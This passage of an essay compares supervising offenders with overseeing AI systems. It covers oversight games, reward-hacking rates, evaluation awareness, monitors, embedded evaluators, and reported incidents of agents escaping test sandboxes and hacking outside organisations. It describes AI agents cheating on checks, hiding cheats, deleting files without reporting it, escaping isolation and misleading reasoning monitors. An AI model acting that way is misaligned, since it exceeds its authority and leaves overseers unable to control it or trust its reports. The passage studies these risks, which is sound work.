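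Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest Houdini were 400 general points above the first Guard and the Guard's side could close that gap in several steps. The last column of the table converts each estimate into the game-rating lead that would give a Houdini the same odds in a single contest.

| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap | Equivalent Houdini lead in one game |
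|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% | None (Guard 12 points ahead) |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% | 323 points |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% | 382 points |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% | 394 points |

Debate looks far better than the other games mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the others. The debate judge's 51.7% is only about 3% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, so it is hardly a success for oversight.

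The success rates also do not measure how much of the difficulty comes from the gap in ability. In Wargames, more able Houdinis were no harder to contain, so the low success rate reflects how badly weak Guards play the game. The slopes are more useful because they measure how much each side gains from general ability. In every game except Backdoor Code, the Guard gains more than the Houdini. If both sides improved by 100 points, the gap would stay the same, but oversight would get easier in those games and harder in Backdoor Code.

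### Better at making traps, no better at hiding them

The stronger Houdinis in Backdoor Code won by producing more traps that worked. When Engels and colleagues looked only at working traps, those written by more able models fooled the Guard no more often than the rest. The models' skill, like Arion Kurtaj's, helped them more in causing harm than in concealing it.

A weak Houdini often fails because its program doesn't run properly, which counts as a win for the Guard. The Guard's success rate therefore includes many contests in which it detected nothing. The rules also don't penalize false alerts, so a Guard that called every program suspicious would win every contest but be useless to a software company.

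The traps were fairly simple, and Engels and colleagues note that they were often obvious to humans. Real attacks can be spread across several files, which might make it easier for a skilled attacker to hide them. It would therefore be risky to conclude that general ability never helps with concealment.

### Overseeing in steps

A weak model that can't oversee a much stronger one might still oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

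Suppose the total gap in general ability is *D* and *n* equal steps cover it. Suppose also that each general point adds one game point in either role, and that a Guard has a head start of *a* game points over a Houdini of the same general ability. At each step the Houdini is then *D*/*n* − *a* game points ahead, so

chance that all *n* steps succeed = [1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*

With a total gap of 400 points, the formula gives these results:

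| Guard's head start at equal general ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

Without a head start, adding steps lowers the chance that oversight succeeds. With two steps, each with a gap of 200 points and a 24% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 5.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when there is no head start. With a head start, a second step helps a little, but by the fourth step the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

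Nesting can help a lot when both the gap and the head start are large. With a gap of 1,600 points and a head start of 1,200, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and four steps succeed 96%. But a head start that large requires a task on which overseeing is much easier than evading at equal ability.

The estimates for the four games use whichever number of steps gives the best result. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number rises as the gap grows. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but a single step is best for larger gaps, because there the Houdinis' steeper slope outweighs the Guards' early advantage.

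### How far to trust the percentages

The Chatbot Arena ratings of the models in the study ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. The success rates for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond that range and assuming that neither side reaches a plateau. The true rates would be lower if strong Guards reached a plateau while Houdinis kept improving, and higher if Houdinis reached one while Guards kept improving. Engels and colleagues finished most of the experiments in April 2025, and their strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which current models have far surpassed.

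The calculation also assumes that once a Guard beats a model in one game, that model can be trusted as the overseer for the next step, but a villager who catches the Mafia player does nothing to make that player honest. It also treats the steps as independent, although the next Guard may miss a fault that the previous one missed.

The Houdinis deceived because they were instructed to, and acting out an escape is very different from actually escaping. The Wargames result also depends on the kinds of stories another model tends to write. In 12% of them, the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, a character who seems to come from a chatbot website.

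Even a high success rate can be too low if oversight must succeed repeatedly. If each round of oversight had a 10% chance of permanent failure, the chance of getting through seven rounds would be 0.9^7, or about 48%. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the half-life of control, the time after which failure becomes more likely than not. The half-life depends on both the chance of failure in each round and how often rounds occur.

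### Judges who know the model is usually right

In the Backdoor Code game, the Guard's job was to look for a trap. But people who check an AI system's work often start by assuming the work is sound, since they tend to use systems they believe are good. Recchia and colleagues tested whether this belief makes people worse at finding mistakes.

In the first study, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions and could discuss them with a version of GPT-4. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This gave them no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong.

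Those two findings are consistent because the model was usually right. If reading both sides raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong, a loss of 5 points on the other three quarters would cancel the gain. (These are invented figures.) An overseer might still accept that trade-off if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct answer. A judge who always deferred to the model would score 75% and detect no errors.

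In the second study, participants searched the internet to check longer answers from the model. One group also received the model's guidance on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Giving an overseer more time to check can therefore increase misplaced trust if the overseer uses the time to look for confirmation.

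Earlier work had been more hopeful. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right when their conversation went beyond one turn. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the pattern suggests that many people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. They could do better that way than either people or the model alone without spotting any flaw in the model's reasoning.

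That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI systems typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but tended to do better than either alone when the people were better.

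### Judging research proposals without an answer key

An overseer may also have to judge work that nobody can mark as right or wrong. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI model from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and rated one at least two points above the other. A model passes a pair if it prefers the proposal that the researcher rated higher.

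The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would match those labels on 77%, based on comparing each label with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs that a single other researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83%.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will typically score within about five points of 50%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would probably still have scored about 60%. However, Fable 5 scored only 48% when it used little reasoning and improved as it used more, which suggests some real skill.

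Fable 5 also made one kind of mistake repeatedly. It matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Subtracting those matches from its total leaves only about four among the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. The models' explanations indicate that they gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question, although they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. An overseer with such a predictable weakness would be easier to fool than its average score suggests.

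Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of independent work. Their general ability had not carried over to this task, so they may still have been on what Engels and colleagues call the lower plateau.

The researchers' preferences may also be a poor guide to which proposals would produce good research. A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* objected that both sides had too few resources to reach considered opinions, and estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. This matches the schedule, which allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for each group of 15 proposals. The researchers may have shared first impressions that more time would have changed.

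Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *SoundnessBench*, from 1,099 machine-learning proposals. They reconstructed the proposals from conference submissions and labelled them with reviewers' soundness scores. A test of that size would reduce the margin of error from about ten points to about three, but would still leave doubt about whether the human scores are right.

### How often AI agents cheat

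These experiments measure how well an overseer performs when there is misbehavior to find. How often AI systems misbehave without being told to is a separate question, which researchers often study through reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to pass an automatic check without doing the task properly.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

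Small differences between models could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Some of the most capable models were among those that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, so greater capability does not have to mean more cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found no clear trend between capability and cheating. Every model that the institute checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. The institute thinks that how often a model cheats depends heavily on how developers train it.

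How well a model behaves can also depend on the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier relative of GPT-6.2 Astra, took forbidden actions in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than two older OpenAI models did. A low rate of forbidden actions on ordinary office tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves when its job is to break into computers.

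Other agents' behaviour also affects whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% did after seeing a cheat accepted. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat offered limited protection, since 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

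As with the flaw in Idaho's prison tablets, only one agent has to find a way to cheat for others to use it. If an overseer catches the first cheat but leaves the method where other agents can read it, many more cases may follow. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone could therefore badly underestimate how often the same model would cheat in a team.

### Less cheating or better hiding?

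A published cheating rate, like a recorded breach rate for offenders, counts only the violations that were detected, so a model could score low because it has little tendency to cheat or because it is good at hiding it.

The amount of cheating an audit finds can depend heavily on the auditor's methods. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks and checked 1,518 records of their work one by one. Under normal instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. He contrasts this with two earlier audits. One, by the US standards agency NIST, found cheating in 0.3% of records, and the other found it in 3.4% of successful ones. The audits covered different models and did not all count the same thing, so thoroughness explains only part of the difference. NIST warns that its figures show what its checking tool detected and are not an absolute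 claim about any model.

Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own computer systems. An auditor who watched only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

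Better hiding could explain GPT-6.2 Astra's measured cheating rate of 0.8% only if it were extraordinarily good. If Gray Swan's test caught every cheat by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6.2 Astra really cheated just as often, the test would have caught only 0.8 of every 62.8 cheats by GPT-6.2 Astra and missed almost 99% of them. A smaller effect is easier to believe. If GPT-6.2 Astra hid three cheats out of four, its true rate would be 3.2%, four times the published figure but still far below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

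Some cheats are also hard to hide from a test that records what happened. If an agent deletes another team's file, the file is gone whether or not the agent mentions it. Hiding a cheat should matter more when the overseer relies on the agent's own account. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though in some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating either.

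AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds. It estimated how much its automatic monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found. This test cannot measure how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating that no one has noticed. AISI also warns that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the collection, a selection problem that also affects court cases about offenders.

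A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests did better against monitors that read its reasoning. If that awareness affected its behaviour in Gray Swan's scenarios, the 0.8% cheating rate could be accurate for the test but underestimate cheating in ordinary use.

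Researchers could estimate how much hiding lowers the recorded rate of cheating by instructing weak and strong models to cheat as discreetly as they can in some runs. They would mix these with ordinary runs and measure what share of the instructed cheating the test catches for each model. If it caught 20% of a strong model's instructed cheating, a recorded rate of 0.8% would imply a true rate of about 4%. This correction assumes that a model hides its own cheating about as well as it hides cheating on instruction. It also works only for runs in which the model behaves as it would outside a test.

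## What carries over from offenders to AI systems

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts the evidence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* into means (what harmful actions AI agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). These terms come from criminal investigation, but apart from such borrowing, AI researchers seem to make little use of the evidence on offenders. Any parallel here that is not attributed to a named author is therefore an inference.

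### Three positions on the capability gap

One position is that oversight weakens as the gap in capability grows. Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight's success rates, already low in most of their games at a gap of 400 points, fall further as the gap widens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also thinks that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance. People who hold this view can accept that restrictions help, but still argue that the weaker party designs them and the stronger party can look for flaws. Kathleen Horvatits came close to this view when she expected some people on probation to know too much for officers to monitor.

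Others trust structural safeguards more, such as limiting access, making tampering visible and using independent checks. Engels and colleagues give this view some support too, recommending that designers choose oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the evader. In their Backdoor Code game, even the strongest attackers did not do much better than 50% against the weakest Guards. Brian Kelly took a similarly hopeful view of probation.

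These two positions are partly compatible, because the pessimists describe what happens when one side improves and the rules stay the same, while the others want to change the rules. They disagree about whether anyone can keep finding rules that a far more capable party cannot get around. Neither the games nor the probation record tests this, because the capability gaps in both were modest.

A sceptic could reject the comparison between offenders and AI systems. Nobody seems to have set out this argument in full, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of it. The paper notes that continuous monitoring is neither practical nor socially acceptable for humans but is feasible for AI agents, which also leave detailed logs for others to audit. The sceptic can add that many of the constraints on offenders, such as fear of prison and the need to sleep,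 were specific to humans. The offender record could therefore make overseeing AI look harder than it is, because officers lacked good tools, or easier than it is, because offenders were slow and had a lot to lose.

The sceptic is right that the polygraph trials and tag studies do not predict how often a monitor will catch an AI agent. The objection is weaker when applied to mistakes in reasoning, such as treating a low count of recorded breaches as proof of good behaviour, because those mistakes are the same whoever is under supervision.

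### What each overseer can do

| | Person on probation | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a situation | Impossible | The overseer can rerun a copy from a recorded point |
| Looking inside | Interviews and polygraph tests | Written reasoning and internal signals, both incomplete |
| Changing behaviour | Treatment, sanctions and incentives | Retraining, then fresh tests |
| Deterrence | Prison or loss of a job | No clear equivalent |
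| Speed and numbers | One person at human speed | Many copies working day and night |
| Size of the gap | Within the human range | May grow with each new model |
| Surprise | Unannounced visits | The model may recognise a test |

Being able to rerun the supervised system is probably the biggest advantage an overseer of AI has. In one 2026 incident, an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during what should have been a closed exercise. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later reran the model from chosen points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A court can't return Conor Fitzpatrick to his plea hearing to test whether a different warning would have changed what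 he did afterward.

Reruns can also show that a model's good behavior was luck. Another Anthropic model worked out that it was on the real internet and stopped its attack, but in most of the reruns it carried on. Someone who had seen only the original run would have credited the model with restraint. A probation officer can't make this check, because an offender's decision can't be rerun.

Repetition allows an overseer to put a limit on how often a model misbehaves. If the chance of misbehaviour in each run is *p*, then

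chance that *n* independent runs are all clean = (1 − *p*)^*n*

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, an overseer can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a model that performs 100,000 similar tasks a day could still misbehave in almost 1,000 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which models played a research assistant at an AI company. The tests examined whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the exercise from real use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of being evaluated affected their behaviour.

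Offenders also behave better when they expect a visit. Mythos 5, by contrast, acted recklessly in a real environment that it treated as a test. In a simulated version of the incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models took such actions about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. The 30% figure could therefore overestimate how often they would do so in the real world, and Anthropic is cautious about applying it there.

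Deterrence is harder to transfer to AI systems. Fitzpatrick apparently obeyed his conditions once he had spent time in jail and faced a heavier sentence. The closest parallel in the AI experiments is perhaps Kouremetis's strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant failure. Cheating fell sharply under those instructions, but they also listed the forbidden actions, so the threat itself may have contributed little.

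### Agents that left their test environments

An officer can supervise a client more skilled than they are by restricting the client to approved devices. AI companies try something similar with sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to let a model work without affecting anything outside. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had reached other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability.

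OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately and offline. In May some began leaving messages for one another, and others got onto the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for answers to their test. The agents needed software from a shared internal service, and they got out through flaws in that service. OpenAI's security team closed some of the gaps after an outage in early July, but by 8 July agents had found others.

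This is good evidence for the pessimists, because the agents used skill to defeat the restrictions. Like the Ohio prisoners, they had to devise their own way around them, whereas Arion Kurtaj and Fitzpatrick could use an ordinary device.

Anthropic's models needed much less skill to leave their test environment. In all four of its incidents, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the models in the first three incidents used basic techniques, and that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Overseers therefore cannot rely mainly on victims to detect intrusions. In OpenAI's case, however, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI security alert led to the discovery of what OpenAI's agents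 had done.

Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented its incidents. That seems likely, but OpenAI also intended to isolate its agents, and they still got out. A restriction works only if the supervised party cannot break it, or if somebody notices quickly when it does.

OpenAI also found that the setup around a model greatly affects its conduct. When OpenAI gave the model the instructions and software used in the ordinary ChatGPT product, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold. The model was no less capable, so this supports the case for structure. But OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, and it designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong.

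The choice of tasks also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one the models had solved before. OpenAI now trains models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible.

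Others have reported incidents similar to those the two companies disclosed. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British safety evaluation which found that agents powered by both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Like court files on offenders, METR's list includes only incidents that someone noticed.

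### What restrictions cost

After the incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for the models it planned to release and moved staff to security and alignment work. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and described the result as "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Earlier that month, it had paused access to a different model, which could work on a task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that limited internal use of this model had exposed failures that its pre-release tests had missed.

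Computer bans similarly harm people like Tommy DeVoss, whose ban kept him out of college. But appeals courts can overturn a ban that restricts a person too much. For AI, the pressure to loosen restrictions comes mostly from developers and customers, who want agents that can go online and complete tasks.

Exceptions are also a problem in both settings. Probation officers let clients use an employer's computer because they need to work, and OpenAI let its agents reach a software service because they needed programs. In both cases, the overseer's best controls did not cover the exception. Closing every exception would make supervision easier, but overseers then couldn't see how a model would behave with internet access, which users will eventually want to give it.

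OpenAI now bases some restrictions on capability. It requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in this kind of training or in tests. The judge who banned Jeffrey Johnson from the internet also treated skill as a reason for tighter control. A company can at least test a model's skill before choosing restrictions, although it may underestimate what many copies can do together.

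### Tools that an overseer has to trust

Overseers can make up for their own limits with tools, as probation officers do with monitoring software. AI companies now use AI for much of their monitoring because there are too many records for people to read. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. A person who spent five minutes on each flagged transcript and worked 1,600 hours a year would need almost 480 years to review them all.

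The company then has to decide how far to trust the search. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which also used AI, overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The larger scan found all four known incidents and nothing else as severe. This is encouraging, but four incidents are a small sample. A scan with a 50% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one with a 70% chance would do so 24% of the time. Claude may also miss the same things when reviewing a transcript that it missed when producing one.

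A monitor can also be misled by a false account. An overseer who can check what a model did has less need to accept its explanation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled them into treating everything as simulated. The man who lied to a polygraph examiner about his devices had less success, because a search followed. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour in its tests.

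OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved these monitors using what it learned from investigating the incident, so the calculation probably overstates how well they would have done at the time. The monitors may do worse against a new kind of misbehaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports OpenAI's own statement that its later Astra model still sometimes tries to evade human oversight.

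Even a good monitor is of little use if the response is slow. In the Hugging Face case, agents gained wide access to the company's systems about two days after finding login details. Harris County's pretrial agency allowed itself that long just to tell a court about a tampered tag. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, each false alert that staff cannot explain in time stops somebody's work.

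### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues offer a way to combine these effects. They study oversight of AI research and development, much of which AI systems now do themselves. To have oversight, in their sense, people must understand the process and exercise informed control over it. They then define

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Achieved oversight differs from the capability gap, since an overseer may know less than the supervised party and still achieve all the oversight needed, or know enough and fail to use that knowledge. Chan and colleagues also separate achieved oversight from capacity (the expertise, staff and tools available), because an organisation may skip oversight through negligence or to save money.

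OpenAI had plenty of unused capacity for oversight in July. It already monitored written reasoning in many training runs, but not in the tests where the incident happened. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand how serious this was. British police forces also had officers who knew they should visit people but did not get round to it. More technical skill alone would not have fixed either problem.

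Greater capability affects both how much oversight AI systems need and how much people can provide. More capable systems may make fewer errors, which reduces the oversight needed, but they also produce more work to check and raise the stakes of each decision. They can free researchers to do more checking and give them better tools for it, but their work may be harder to understand, and people who no longer write the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes in it.

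In an invented example, a company needs to check 100 pieces of AI-written work a week but manages only 80, leaving 20 unchecked. Its next model is more reliable, so the share of its work that needs checking halves, but it produces five times as much. The company now needs to check 250 pieces a week. With AI tools, its reviewers manage 200, which is still 80%, but 50 pieces now go unchecked.

Chan and colleagues focus on changes in the need for oversight rather than calculating an actual gap, because people disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile. Their proposed measurements include counting how often a company's normal safeguards catch an AI system instructed to undermine research, and looking for defects in finished work and comparing the results by how closely people oversaw it.

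The skill of the hackers on bail seems to have increased the need for oversight more than it reduced the officers' effectiveness. If AI systems follow the same pattern, a company could catch the same share of violations every year and still become less safe, because the violations it missed would do more damage.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A company's staff may hesitate to report a problem that would delay a release. Outsiders have less reason to hesitate, but they may miss the same problems as the company if they see only what it chooses to share.

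METR's earlier work with OpenAI had this weakness. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR's measurement of the model also depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. OpenAI later asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July when they examined the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs in May and the security alert on 19 July fell outside that week.

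Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, and thinks they should hold no shares in companies they assess. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six people, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but can require them to remove information in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, so it evidently thinks some lessons from supervising people carry over.

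METR's first report under closer access concerned the speed of Anthropic's research, not misbehaviour. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment. METR also reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take some of the report's conclusions on trust.

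OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, which it introduces in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research are spending four months there investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026) reports that METR will look for problems that internal monitoring missed in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, while Goodfire studies signals inside the models. OpenAI can remove confidential information from published reports, but a committee of its board can read the full versions.

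OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to act without being forced to.

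The limits matter because an evaluator who must agree the scope in advance is like an officer who phones before a visit. METR has asked for broader powers when investigating serious incidents, including to run the models involved and study their training data. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what it could and could not examine, which at least helps readers judge how far to trust a clean report.

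Outside evaluators can also help before they examine anything. Anthropic found the transcripts its first search had missed, and the fourth incident, while collecting records to share with METR.
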